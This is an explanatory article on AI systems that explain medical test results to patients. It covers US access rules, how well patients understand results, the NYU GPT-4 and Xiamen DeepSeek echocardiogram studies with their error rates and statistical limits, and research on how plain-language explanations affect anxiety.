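# AI systems that explain medical test results to patients: accuracy, tone and oversight

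## How test results reach patients and where an AI explanation can fail

AI systems that explain medical test results turn a laboratory value, a specialist's report or a heart monitor summary into a plain-language account for the patient. Most use a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some patients paste a result into a general chatbot. Others use a tool inside their patient portal, the website or app where they read their medical records. Quest, a laboratory company, and Epic, whose software runs many hospital portals, both offer such a tool. Demand has grown because patients can now often open a result before their clinician has discussed it with them or even read it, so the software's explanation may be the only one they have for hours or days. Much of the dispute about these systems is over whether patients should see explanations that no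 clinician has checked.

### Why patients see results first

Americans have long had a legal right to their medical records, but getting them could be slow. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, gave providers up to thirty days to answer a request, and hospitals often held back laboratory and imaging results until a clinician had looked at them. Congress changed the default in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which prohibits "information blocking", meaning unreasonable interference with access to electronic health information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) wrote the regulations, which have applied to health care providers since April 5, 2021.

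ONC judges each case on its facts, but according to its *When would a delay in fulfilling a request for access* (2021), a provider probably breaks the rules if its policy is to hold laboratory results "for any period of time" so that the ordering clinician can review them or tell the patient personally. A provider probably also breaks the rules if it delays sending records to an app the patient has authorized, so outside software can receive a result as early as the portal does.

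Providers must respond promptly when a patient asks for test results, but they need not publish results unprompted, according to ONC's *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results* (2021). ONC treats a delay after the patient has logged in to the portal as likely interference. Many accounts overstate the requirement a little by describing it as a duty to release every result immediately. Many hospitals responded to the requirement by making immediate release their standard setting.

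A provider may still generally delay releasing results if the individual patient requests it, as ONC's *Can an actor grant a patient’s request to delay the release* explains. Texas and Kentucky require a three-day hold on reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer and on some genetic tests, but neither law covers an ordinary echocardiogram. The law firm Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update* reports more than 2,500 complaints to ONC's portal by July 2026 but no public penalty against a provider. It also notes that the government withdrew a proposed exception for patients' preferences in December 2025, so providers who delay results at a patient's request are relying on guidance without the force of law.

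The rules on patient access are still changing. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that a federal health-technology rule in October 2026 postponed the proposed changes to information-blocking rules. A month later, according to Pennic (2026) in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, a new HIPAA rule set a 15-day deadline for access and made transfers to personal health apps free.

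In the UK and the EU, patients' right to see their results comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and British patients can read radiology reports and other results in the NHS App (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*). The GDPR gives an organization a month to answer an ordinary request, so how soon a European patient sees a scan report depends more on the local software than on the law.

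### How well patients understand what they see

In a 2023 survey of more than 8,000 people, 96% preferred immediate release of test results, even before talking to their provider, according to UCHealth's *Can AI translations of medical test results reduce confusion and anxiety* (2025). Seeing results before that conversation increased worry in 8%.

Understanding is harder to measure. The main national figures come from the 2024 Health Information National Trends Survey, a US government survey of adults. Jemar Bather of New York University and colleagues analyzed it in *Patient Viewing and Comprehension of Immediately Released Test Results*, which appeared in JAMA Network Open in August 2026; Rutgers' *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026) reproduces the methods and results. The team took the 4,982 respondents who had been offered online access to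 their records and had undergone a test in the past year. Of these, 68.6% had looked at results before hearing from a clinician. The survey then asked this group how well they understood what the results showed and what they meant for their care:

| Self-rated understanding | Share of those who looked first |
|---|---|
| Very well | 34.9% |
| Well | 31.7% |
| Fairly well | 26.8% |
| Poorly | 6.6% |

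One patient in fifteen has trouble understanding their results if "fairly well" counts as understanding, and one in three does if it doesn't. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) used the same survey with the stricter definition and found that 66% understood the results they saw first. 89% of patients reported that their clinicians usually or always explain things clearly, but that question used a different scale, so the 23-point gap is only a rough guide. Among patients with the highest digital literacy, 77% understood their results, compared with 53% among those with the lowest. Education made no significant difference to understanding. Only 28% of all patients with recent results recalled being offered a choice about seeing them early.

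These are patients' own ratings, and nobody tested whether they had read their results correctly. A patient who confidently misreads a report counts as someone who understood it, which is why Richwine and colleagues warn that their figure may be too high. The survey also did not separate normal results from abnormal ones. A normal cholesterol value is easy to understand, so patients with abnormal results may well have more trouble. In Rutgers' *Most patients view their test results before their doctor* (2026), Bather's co-author José Pagán proposed plain-language AI summaries as one remedy.

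### Numbers, reports and recordings

The results an AI system has to explain vary a lot by test. A blood test gives a number beside a reference range, the values a laboratory treats as normal. Laboratories usually set this range to cover the middle 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in twenty falls outside it. With twenty independent tests, a healthy person has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of at least one flagged value. (Tests on a real panel are not fully independent, so the true figure is lower.) A flag on its own means little, but patients can't easily know that. *User-Centered System Design for Communicating Clinical Laboratory Test Results* points out that portals often show these numbers in a table originally meant for clinicians, and the review *Communicating blood test results in primary care* found that reference ranges confused some patients. Lustria, Atrinawati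 and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, add that access alone does not ensure patients can tell when or how to act.

After a scan or an echocardiogram, one specialist writes a report for another. Even familiar words in the report can mislead patients. Liz Salmi, a patient advocate with a brain tumor, told UCHealth that she took offense when she first read "unremarkable" in her MRI report, where the word means normal.

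An echocardiogram is an ultrasound examination of the heart, and three of its usual findings come up repeatedly in research on AI explanations:

- The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat: a ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after the beat has an ejection fraction of 70/120, or 58%, which is normal.
- Valve findings describe a valve that opens too narrowly (stenosis) or leaks backward (regurgitation), usually graded as mild, moderate or severe, with "trace" for a leak so small that many healthy people have one.
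- A pericardial effusion is fluid in the sac around the heart, often harmless in small amounts but dangerous if it builds up enough to squeeze the heart.

An ambulatory monitor, which the patient wears for a day or longer, records far more data than anyone will read. A heart that beats 70 times a minute beats about 100,000 times a day, so a two-week patch records about 1.4 million beats. Software sorts them, a technician typically checks selected stretches, and the clinician receives a few pages listing the lowest, average and highest heart rate, the number of extra beats, any pauses and the time spent in abnormal rhythms. An AI explanation summarizes those pages, which are already a summary of the recording. If the software misclassified electrical noise as an abnormal rhythm, an LLM given only the text of the report cannot detect the error.

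### From report to explanation

Someone gives the LLM the text of the result and an instruction, such as to explain it in words a twelve-year-old would follow. The model breaks this input into small units of text, calculates how probable each possible next unit is given everything before it, picks one, adds it and repeats until the explanation is complete. Training on huge amounts of text lets it turn "trace mitral regurgitation" into "a tiny leak in one valve". But this basic procedure does not compare the finished sentences with the report, though a developer can add such a check. If the report has a gap, the model may fill it with what explanations of similar reports usually contain.

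The model also usually lacks the reason for the test, the earlier results and the patient's symptoms, unless the patient types them in or the portal supplies them. This missing context can matter more than the wording, because an explanation can match every line of a report and still mislead the patient. An ejection fraction of 45% is slightly low. For a patient who had 60% last year, it is a decline whose cause needs to be found, but for one who had 30% after a heart attack, it is good news. Justin Honce, a neuroradiologist at UCHealth, notes that a growing tumor and the after-effects of radiation can look very similar on a scan, and that the oncologist who knows the treatment history can help tell them apart.

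### Four ways to get it wrong

The following report is invented, as are the explanations of it.

> *Invented echocardiogram report.* Left ventricle normal in size, ejection fraction 45% (mildly reduced). Moderate aortic stenosis. Trace mitral regurgitation. Small pericardial effusion, new since the previous study, with no sign of pressure on the heart. Suggest repeat echocardiogram in two weeks.

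| Failure | What the patient reads | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: a statement that the result does not support | "There are no blood clots in your heart." | Nothing about clots |
| Omission: a finding left out | No mention of fluid around the heart | A new, small effusion |
| Severity error: a true finding made more or less serious than it is | "One valve is very slightly narrowed." | Moderate stenosis |
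| Wrong advice on what to do next | "You can discuss this at your next yearly check-up." | A repeat scan in two weeks |

The invented sentence about clots is easy to miss because it sounds like something a heart scan would show and is pleasant to read. A reader can catch it by looking for each sentence of the explanation in the report. Catching the missing effusion requires looking for each of the report's findings in the explanation. A patient who reads the explanation because the report is incomprehensible can't do either check very well. The failures also reinforce each other, because once the effusion is left out, the repeat scan seems pointless and the yearly check-up seems like sensible advice.

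All four examples give false reassurance by making a result seem harmless when it needs attention. Explanations can also cause needless alarm. "You have a leaking heart valve" is literally true of trace regurgitation but would frighten many people for no reason. Honce's team found both kinds of error when it had ChatGPT summarize 30 scan reports. One summary called the vertebral artery, which supplies the brain, "a smaller artery in your neck", while others overstated mild sinus disease and recommended unnecessary follow-up.

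### Who checks the explanation

Under the most cautious arrangement, a clinician reads every draft and approves, edits or rejects it before the patient sees it. This can stop any of the four failures if the clinician compares the draft with the result. Review takes time, and Honce told UCHealth in 2025 that this was why he did not expect health systems to adopt AI translations of complex radiology reports soon. Review also fits poorly with immediate release, because a hospital can hold back the explanation until the clinician has read it, but generally not the result. The patient may therefore spend the wait alone with the original report and access to a chatbot.

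A hospital can instead send explanations without prior review and have clinicians check some of them afterward. This is much cheaper and can expose a recurring fault, but it does little to protect the individual patient. Alabed and colleagues estimated that 0.9% of simplified radiology reports contain clinically significant errors, based on only two studies. At that rate, about 90 of 10,000 explanations would contain such an error. A clinician who checked a random 5% would expect to find four or five of them, after the patients had already read them, and would miss the other 85 or so.

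When patients consult a chatbot on their own, normally nobody checks the answer. KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* describes Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee whose doctor had messaged her that her blood tests were fine overall. She had noticed a high carbon dioxide value and a low anion gap, a figure calculated from the salts in the blood. She wrote back to ask about them and put the results into Claude while she waited. The answer contained nothing alarming, and she stayed calm. Four weeks and a couple of further messages later, her doctor ordered repeat tests, which came back normal. Had Claude wrongly reassured her, no clinician could have corrected it, because none had seen what it wrote.

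## The NYU echocardiogram study: accuracy as judged by specialists

*Evaluating patient-oriented echocardiogram reports augmented by artificial intelligence*, published in JACC: Cardiovascular Imaging in July 2024, was the first careful test of AI explanations of echocardiograms. Jacob Martin, a cardiology fellow at NYU Langone Health in New York, and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 100 echocardiogram reports for patients and asked specialists to grade the rewrites. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, released in March 2023, with much stronger models, so the study's error rates don't describe what a patient would get today. Its method is still in use, though, and the argument over its most reassuring result applies to any model.

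### How the specialists graded the explanations

NYU licensed a private copy of GPT-4, which let its clinicians use real patient records without breaching privacy rules, according to NYU Langone Health. The 100 reports came from ordinary echocardiograms, in which the operator holds the probe against the chest. The patients' median age was 66, and 23% had a left ventricle that contracted too weakly, as Baranwal (2024) reported in *ChatGPT AI-Empowered Echo Reports Simplify Findings and Save Time for Patients*.

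Five board-certified echocardiographers, cardiologists who specialize in reading these scans, graded the explanations on five-point scales. They judged whether each explanation could be sent unchanged, how accurate it was, how much of the important information it contained, how easy it was to understand and how well it represented the measurements. They also judged how much each inaccuracy or gap mattered, according to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT makes echo reports readable for patients*. Separate scales for accuracy and completeness strengthen the design, because a single accuracy score would have hidden the omissions.

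| What the specialists judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit to send without changes | 73% agreed or strongly agreed, 13% neutral, 14% unacceptable |
| Accuracy | 84% "all true", 16% "mostly correct" |
| Important information included | 76% all of it, 15% most, 7% about half, 2% less than half |
| Measurements well represented | 54% strongly agreed, 36% agreed |

Omissions were more common than inaccuracies. The typical explanation was 1,216 characters long, compared with 2,150 for the original report. Some of that shortening is desirable, since few patients need every chamber measurement, but nine of the 100 explanations left out about half or more of what the specialists considered important. The 16% of explanations with inaccuracies includes those with trivial errors, so it isn't comparable with the 0.9% that Alabed and colleagues estimated for clinically significant errors in simplified radiology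 reports.

If 84 explanations were fully true and 76 were complete, between 60 and 76 were both. The specialists judged 73 fit to send. If the number that were both true and complete was close to 60, the specialists were willing to send a dozen or so explanations despite an error or a gap. Their standard for sending an explanation would then be looser than "correct and complete", though it may still have been sensible, since doctors' own explanations also leave things out.

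Baranwal splits the 73% into 29% that the cardiologists could accept without edits and 44% that they could accept with some revisions, but NYU and AuntMinnie both report that all 73% were suitable without changes. The most likely explanation is that 29% is the share of "strongly agree" answers and 44% the share of "agree", and that Baranwal relabeled them.

Agreement among the echocardiographers was low. Martin's team attributed this to differences in how physicians like to write reports, and suggested that future systems could adapt to each doctor's preferences. That reasonably explains disagreements over style. Disagreements over whether a statement was true or an omission mattered would be more worrying, because the headline percentages would then depend heavily on which five specialists NYU had asked.

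### What lay readers thought

Twelve people without clinical training compared the explanations with the original reports. They found 70% of the explanations much easier to understand, 27% a little easier and 3% about the same. In 85% of cases, they preferred to have the explanation alongside the original. They expected only half of the explanations to reduce their worry, mostly slightly, and were neutral or more anxious about the rest. These readers had to imagine being the patient, since none of the reports were about their own hearts.

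The readability scores improved less than these opinions might suggest. The team used the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the US school grade needed to read a text. The median grade fell from 10.8 for the reports to 9.4 for the explanations. It fell to 7.3 once the team removed technical phrases that GPT-4 had copied from the reports, so much of the remaining difficulty came from those phrases.

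Neither the survey nor the formula tested whether readers understood the result correctly. A reader can find a sentence clear even when it is wrong, as one of the study's examples shows.

### The effusion that became small

In the one error that NYU published, GPT-4 wrote that "a small amount of fluid, known as a pleural effusion," was present around the patient's right lung. The original report did not give the size of the effusion, so GPT-4 had added the word "small" itself. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and an echocardiogram can show it because the lungs lie beside the heart.

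"Small" is therefore a fabrication. If there was only a little fluid, GPT-4 guessed correctly, but the claim was still unsupported. If there was a lot, "small" is also a severity error, and it falsely reassured the patient about something that may need treatment. Fluid often collects around the lungs when the heart is failing, and a large effusion can make it hard to breathe. A patient who has been getting more breathless all week and reads that the amount is small may decide to wait for the next appointment.

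NYU did not explain why the model chose the word "small". It may have used the word because the report didn't specify the amount of fluid and "small pleural effusion" is a very common phrase in medical writing. The request for a patient-friendly text may also have contributed, because "a small amount of fluid" sounds gentler than "fluid".

The error is also hard to catch because the fluid, its medical name and the side of the body are all correct. A reviewer who checks whether the report mentions an effusion will find that it does and may well stop there. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to check one adjective against the report. A safe version would have been just as easy to read: "There is some fluid around your right lung, and your doctor can tell you how much."

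"Mostly correct" fairly describes GPT-4's sentence, but the label measures how much of the text is true, and a single wrong word can endanger a patient.

### Were any of the errors dangerous?

Accounts of the study disagree on whether any of the inaccurate explanations were potentially dangerous. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model Can Help Explain Echocardiogram Reports* (2024) and AuntMinnie both report that the specialists rated none of the explanations with incorrect or missing information as potentially dangerous. Baranwal agrees about missing information but reports that, of the 16 inaccurate explanations, eight were potentially dangerous, four needed correction but were not dangerous, and four probably needed no correction.

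In its announcement, NYU says only that no explanation with *missing* information was potentially dangerous. This fits either version, but a hospital announcing good results would have had good reason to say the same of inaccurate explanations if it could. Baranwal's figures are also specific and add up to 16. However, two outlets independently report no dangerous errors of either kind, and Baranwal seems to have mislabeled the answers about fitness to send, so the same could have happened here.

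Eight dangerous explanations in 100 would rule out unsupervised use. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count, runs from about 3.5% to 15%. The more favorable version, with no dangerous errors, is much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

### What 100 clean explanations can show

Doctors faced this problem in the 1990s, when surgeons who had taken up keyhole operations reported series of patients with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a shortcut, now known as the rule of three, that the statistician James Hanley had popularized in 1983. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is greater than 30.

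The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each explanation has the same probability *p* of containing a dangerous error, independently of the others. The chance that one explanation is free of such errors is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would be so lucky that it happened only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

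Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 100 explanations the limit is 3% (2.95% without the approximation). *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* (2013) gives a hospital example with the same number, in which 100 low-risk heart patients go to ordinary beds without heart monitoring and none has a cardiac arrest. This suggests that the policy is fairly safe, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

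The table lists several possible true rates of dangerous explanations. For each rate, it gives the chance that a study the size of NYU's would find none, and the number to expect if a hospital system sent out 100,000 explanations.

| True rate of dangerous errors | Chance that 100 explanations contain none | Expected number in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 500 |
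| 0.1% | 90% | 100 |

So even a system that endangered one patient in 100 would have better than a one-in-three chance of passing this test.

The 3,000 in the first row is an upper limit rather than a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% limits can cause problems when people use them in further calculations or decisions. It proposes a Bayesian alternative, which starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate seemed before the study, and updates it with the data. The choice of prior matters a great deal when the count is zero. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would now expect a rate of about 1%, or 1,000 dangerous explanations in 100,000. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, would halve that estimate. The paper therefore recommends using whatever else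 is known, which here could include error rates from similar systems. A hospital deciding whether to drop clinician review would still want to know the upper limit, because it is the highest rate that the evidence hasn't made implausible.

### How many explanations would be enough

By the rule of three, showing with the same confidence that fewer than one explanation in 1,000 is dangerous requires 3/0.001, or 3,000, explanations with no dangerous errors, thirty times as many as in the NYU study. If a specialist needed five minutes to compare each explanation with its report, reviewing the whole set once would take 250 hours.

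Even a good system might fail such a test. If its true rate of dangerous errors were one in 2,000, half the rate the standard allows, it would have a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 explanations without one. Researchers can allow one such error, but they then need a sample of about 4,750 explanations.

The calculation also assumes that the tested reports resemble those the system will explain later. Dangerous errors are probably more likely in sicker patients' reports, which contain more that the system can get wrong. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups for similar reasons. The NYU sample included 23 patients with a weak left ventricle, too few for the shortcut. The full formula puts the upper limit for them at about 12%, even on the favorable version of the results. Finding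 no dangerous errors in a sample of mostly mild or normal reports is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe for sicker patients.

Repeated runs matter too, because an LLM can explain the same report differently each time. Salam, Kravchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 makes cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports easy to understand*, had GPT-4 explain each of 20 heart MRI reports three times with the same prompt. This can reveal inconsistency, but the 60 explanations are not 60 independent cases, since a confusing report may cause errors every time. An error-free record also counts for less once the model or prompt changes, because it came from a different system. Sample size is still a problem in work with newer models. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, found one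 fabrication in 60 echocardiogram explanations and wrote that so small a sample could not establish safety.

### What specialist ratings miss

A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, for any such count, how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. In the NYU study, detection depended on a cardiologist noticing the problem and judging it dangerous. If the specialists recognize only half of dangerous errors, the upper limit doubles to 6%. Nobody measured what share they recognize. Researchers could do so by planting known errors among the explanations and counting how many the specialists catch. The specialists' low agreement with one another is a reason to try this.

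The specialists also read each explanation beside the original report and understood both. This is the right way to measure accuracy, but most patients are in a different position, which matters if the explanations are used unsupervised. An echocardiographer who reads "small" can look for the size in the report, see that it is missing and discount the word. The lay readers liked having both texts, but most patients can't make that check.

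How dangerous a mistake is also depends on what the patient does next, which the specialists had to imagine because the study followed no patients. The same wrong word could be harmless to someone seeing a cardiologist that afternoon but serious for someone with no appointment who is deciding whether to call. Comparing an explanation with the report also could not reveal mistakes in the report itself. An explanation that matched the report would repeat those mistakes in plainer and perhaps more convincing language.

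### Drafts for clinicians to refine

Martin and colleagues wrote that "human oversight remains essential for refinement", and NYU stressed that clinicians should correct inaccuracies before the explanations reach patients. The researchers next planned to measure how explanations drafted by AI and refined by clinicians affect patients' anxiety and satisfaction and clinicians' workload.

Specialists had to read all 100 explanations to find the 73 they would send, and the study offers no way to identify those in advance. A hospital that skipped this review would also send the other 27. Some coverage missed this, including Becker's Hospital Review's *AI improves echocardiogram reports readability*, which presented the 73% as explanations that could go out without human oversight.

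The authors argued that putting a report into plain language probably carries less risk than diagnosis or medical advice. The performance of models from that period gives this some support. In *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues reviewed studies published up to April 2024 and found that ChatGPT did well on written electrocardiogram cases but worse on echocardiography, where the evidence included a test on board-review questions. Rewording a finished report is an easier task, because a cardiologist has already interpreted the images. But the effusion error shows the limit of that argument, because GPT-4 went beyond translation when it decided how much fluid there was, a clinical judgment it made without having seen the scan.

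Martin hoped that AI would help clinicians explain results "at the moment they are released", but clinician review would usually delay the explanation. The NYU team's answer was to make the tools dependable enough to speed up the clinician's work. The study did not measure how long the corrections took or how many errors would have remained afterwards.

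## The 2026 echocardiography study with patients: understanding, anxiety and tone

The lay readers in the NYU study had to imagine being the patient. In early 2026, Sun and colleagues at Xiamen Cardiovascular Hospital in China gave AI explanations to 100 people who had just had their own hearts scanned, and measured their anxiety before and after. The Journal of Medical Internet Research published the results that July. Clinicians checked every explanation before a patient saw it, so the study provides little evidence about unsupervised interpretation.

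### What the system received and wrote

The system used DeepSeek-V3.2, an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each patient, it received the medical history, the current diagnosis or reason for the scan, the findings of the new echocardiogram and the report of an earlier one. This supplies much of the context that a chatbot lacks when a patient pastes in a single report. The model then wrote an explanation in four parts:

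1. the main findings of the new scan
2. how they compare with the earlier scan
3. what the major abnormalities mean in plain language
4. answers to questions the patient is likely to have, with general suggestions

For someone with a chronic heart condition, the comparison may be the most useful part, but it is easy to get wrong. These patients usually know that their heart is weak and want to know whether it is getting weaker. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), cites differences of up to ±14% between observers measuring the ejection fraction. A patient whose ejection fraction goes from 40% to 45% may have improved, or a different person may have traced the edge of the ventricle slightly differently. Describing the change as an improvement could therefore present measurement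 error as good news. The Xiamen raters checked that explanations included important changes, but their published criteria don't mention whether a change was too large to be measurement error.

### Sixty explanations and one unnecessary pacemaker

In the first stage, the team generated explanations for 60 past cases. Two clinicians with experience in cardiac ultrasound scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on four aspects of quality. Kimi 2.5, an LLM from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, did the same.

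| Aspect of quality | Clinicians | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the data | 4.82 | 4.92 |
| Completeness | 4.77 | 4.75 |
| Interpretation of severity and meaning | 4.65 | 4.67 |
| Recommendations | 3.92 | 3.93 |
| Total (out of 20) | 18.15 | 18.28 |

The recommendations scored clearly lowest. Echocardiogram reports often contain little advice, so the model has less source text to rely on when writing recommendations. They are also the part a patient is most likely to act on.

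The one fabrication also concerned treatment. The model inferred from an isolated conduction abnormality, a fault in the heart's electrical system, that the patient needed a pacemaker. Unlike NYU's "small" effusion, this error would have caused alarm. One fabrication in 60 is 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 9%. In response, the team added explicit prohibitions to the prompt.

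Kimi's scores are less informative than they look because the team tested only whether the averages differed, and two raters can give the same average while disagreeing about every explanation. A hospital that wanted to use a second LLM to screen explanations would need to know whether Kimi detected the pacemaker error, which the paper does not report. Sun and colleagues treat Kimi as an exploratory addition and don't suggest that it could replace the clinicians.

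### What patients and relatives thought

The second stage ran from January to March 2026. Half of the 100 patients had chronic heart failure and half had been hospitalized with a heart attack. Their average age was 55, and 86 were men. They were much sicker than NYU's patients, with an average ejection fraction of 29% in the heart failure group. Eighty-five relatives also took part. Each patient received the conventional report first and then the explanation.

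On a scale from 1 to 5, patients gave the explanations average scores of 4.37 for helping them understand the results, 4.31 for addressing their concerns, 4.37 for improving their knowledge of the disease and 4.56 for relieving anxiety. The relatives' averages were within 0.03 of these. The team wrote the questionnaire for this study and did not validate it. They also had no ratings of the conventional report for comparison and, like the NYU team, did not quiz anyone on what the results meant. Patients may also have rated the explanations generously because they were friendly and came from their own hospital.

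Patients over 60 rated the help with understanding at 4.95, compared with 4.00 among younger patients. Outpatients rated it at 4.94 and inpatients at 4.02. Sun and colleagues suggest that older people have more trouble with technical reports and that outpatients have nobody at the bedside to ask. This is plausible, and outpatients are also the most likely to read an explanation alone. Patients with heart failure rated the answers to their concerns at 4.92, compared with 3.70 among patients who had had a heart attack.

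The team calls all of these comparisons exploratory because it made many of them without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive. The figures also contain errors. The paper reports an average total score of 18.62 for patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less, 18.19 for those above 40%, and 17.61 for all patients, but an overall average can't be lower than the averages of both groups. I would be cautious about drawing conclusions from these subgroups.

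### Anxiety before and after

The team measured anxiety with the STAI-6, a short form of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. People rate how far they agree with six statements about how they feel right now, such as "I feel calm", giving a total from 6 (least anxious) to 24. *Probiotics and Maternal Mental Health*, a trial that used the same scale, explains that dividing this total by six and multiplying by twenty converts it to the 20–80 range of the full questionnaire. On that range, researchers have used cut-offs between 39 and 50 for probable clinically significant anxiety.

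| Time of measurement | Average STAI-6 total | Converted to 20–80 |
|---|---|---|
| After the scan, before any report | 8.38 | 27.9 |
| After the conventional report | 20.14 | 67.1 |
| After the AI explanation | 12.78 | 42.6 |

Patients' anxiety rose steeply after the conventional report, then fell by about 63% of that rise after they read the explanation. They were still more anxious than before they saw any result, and their average anxiety score was within the range of the cut-offs.

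The scores are strangely uniform, though. STAI-6 totals are whole numbers, so 100 patients can average 8.38 with a standard deviation of 0.49 only if 62 of them scored 8 and the other 38 scored 9. The percentage increases for each age group imply that nearly all the younger patients then went from 8 to 19, and nearly all those over 60 from 9 to 22. Scores from 100 people with heart disease would normally vary far more. The paper includes no comment on the pattern. It might have come from staff guiding patients through the form or from a mistake in handling the data, but in either case the size of the change is unreliable.

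### Why the order matters

Even if the scores are sound, the study's design could not show that the explanation caused the fall in anxiety. Everyone read the conventional report first, and shock often wears off by itself. Reading any account of the result a second time might also help, as might expecting a "patient-friendly" report to be comforting. Sun and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe the 36% fall from the peak as an upper bound on the effect.

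The study had no control group because withholding the conventional report would have been unethical. A controlled study could instead give everyone the conventional report, measure anxiety, and then randomly choose half of the patients to read the explanation immediately while the others wait and read it afterwards. If anxiety fell by seven points in the first group and five in the group still waiting, the explanation would account for only two points. Other teams have used workable alternatives. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* randomized the order in which 61 patients read the two texts, and a German trial described by The ASCO Post alternately assigned 200 cancer patients to standard or simplified scan reports.

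A randomized trial that did measure anxiety found that simplified reports didn't reduce it. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed 803 online participants either a brain scan report or ChatGPT's simplified version of it. Those who read the simplified version scored slightly higher on a comprehension quiz (5.78 out of 7, compared with 5.61). Anxiety was practically the same in both groups, at 3.24 and 3.23 on a five-point scale. The participants earned 25 cents each for reading a stranger's report, so the trial can't rule out a benefit for real patients, who have much more reason to worry.

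Participants who understood the report better were also more anxious, which the researchers call the "paradox of clarity". They argue that jargon may protect patients by leaving them room for optimism. But the correlation was weak (0.18) and doesn't show that understanding caused the anxiety. The randomized comparison can't establish whether it did, because the correlation implies that a 0.17-point improvement on the quiz would raise anxiety by only about 0.02 points, far too little for the trial to detect.

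### Worry that matches the result

A patient who becomes more worried after reading a clear explanation may simply have understood it. Someone with severe aortic stenosis has good reason to worry, at least enough to keep the next appointment. Studies that count every fall in anxiety as a success will therefore favor explanations that soothe everyone. The following invented example has three patients, with concern and worry on a scale from 0 to 10:

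| Invented result | Concern a cardiologist considers appropriate | Worry after the original report | Worry after a soothing explanation | Worry after a well-matched explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace valve leak | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Mildly reduced ejection fraction | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Severe aortic stenosis | 8 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Average | 4.3 | 6 | 3 | 4.3 |

The soothing explanation produces the lowest average worry, but it leaves the patient with severe stenosis as calm as the one with the trivial leak. The well-matched explanation makes the patient with severe stenosis more worried than the original report did, which would count as a failure in a study of average anxiety. Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking specialists how concerning each result is and checking whether patients worry more about the more concerning results.

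Cathryn Lapedis and colleagues at the University of Michigan did something close to this in a randomized study published in JAMA in January 2025. They gave 2,238 adults one of three pathology reports about prostate cancer, two in standard formats and one in plain language. The plain report involved no AI. Of those who read it, 93% recognized that it showed cancer, compared with 39% and 56% for the standard reports. Readers of the plain report were also more worried than the others when the cancer was high-risk and less worried when it was low-risk. Clear writing can evidently raise or lower worry, and an average across all risk levels would have hidden this.

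In Xiamen, anxiety rose and fell by similar proportions in patients with ejection fractions above and below 40%. Patients with badly weakened hearts therefore seem to have felt about as much relief after the explanations as the rest did. This relief wasn't necessarily false reassurance, since some of those hearts may have been improving. The team had the earlier scans and could have compared patients whose hearts had improved with those whose hearts had worsened, but it did not report this comparison.

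### ChatGPT's concern score

Franco, Leussa and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Patient Comprehension and Risk Perception*, gave ChatGPT a publicly available pathology report from a colonoscopy and asked it to summarize the report in plain language and rate how worrying the result was out of 10. ChatGPT rated it 6, while the 33 gastrointestinal pathologists they surveyed gave an average of 2.75. Of the pathologists, 36% reported that the summary left out key clinical details and 26% found misleading content.

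In a separate survey of 208 patients, 83% found the summary beneficial and 58% rated it "very helpful". This approval is poor evidence that the tone is right, because patients can judge readability but can't tell that a score of 6 should have been nearer 3.

The study used only one report, so it can't show whether ChatGPT generally exaggerates. A model that gave every report a 6 would have produced the same result. A better test would use reports ranging from harmless to urgent, run each several times and define the levels, for example by how soon the patient should speak to a doctor. Still, specialists can check a number more directly than a phrase like "nothing too serious".

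A technically correct word can also alarm a patient. A radiologist quoted in *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* objected to an AI summary that called a liver haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) a "tumour", because a cancer patient might think they had a second cancer.

### How a kind tone can make a model less accurate

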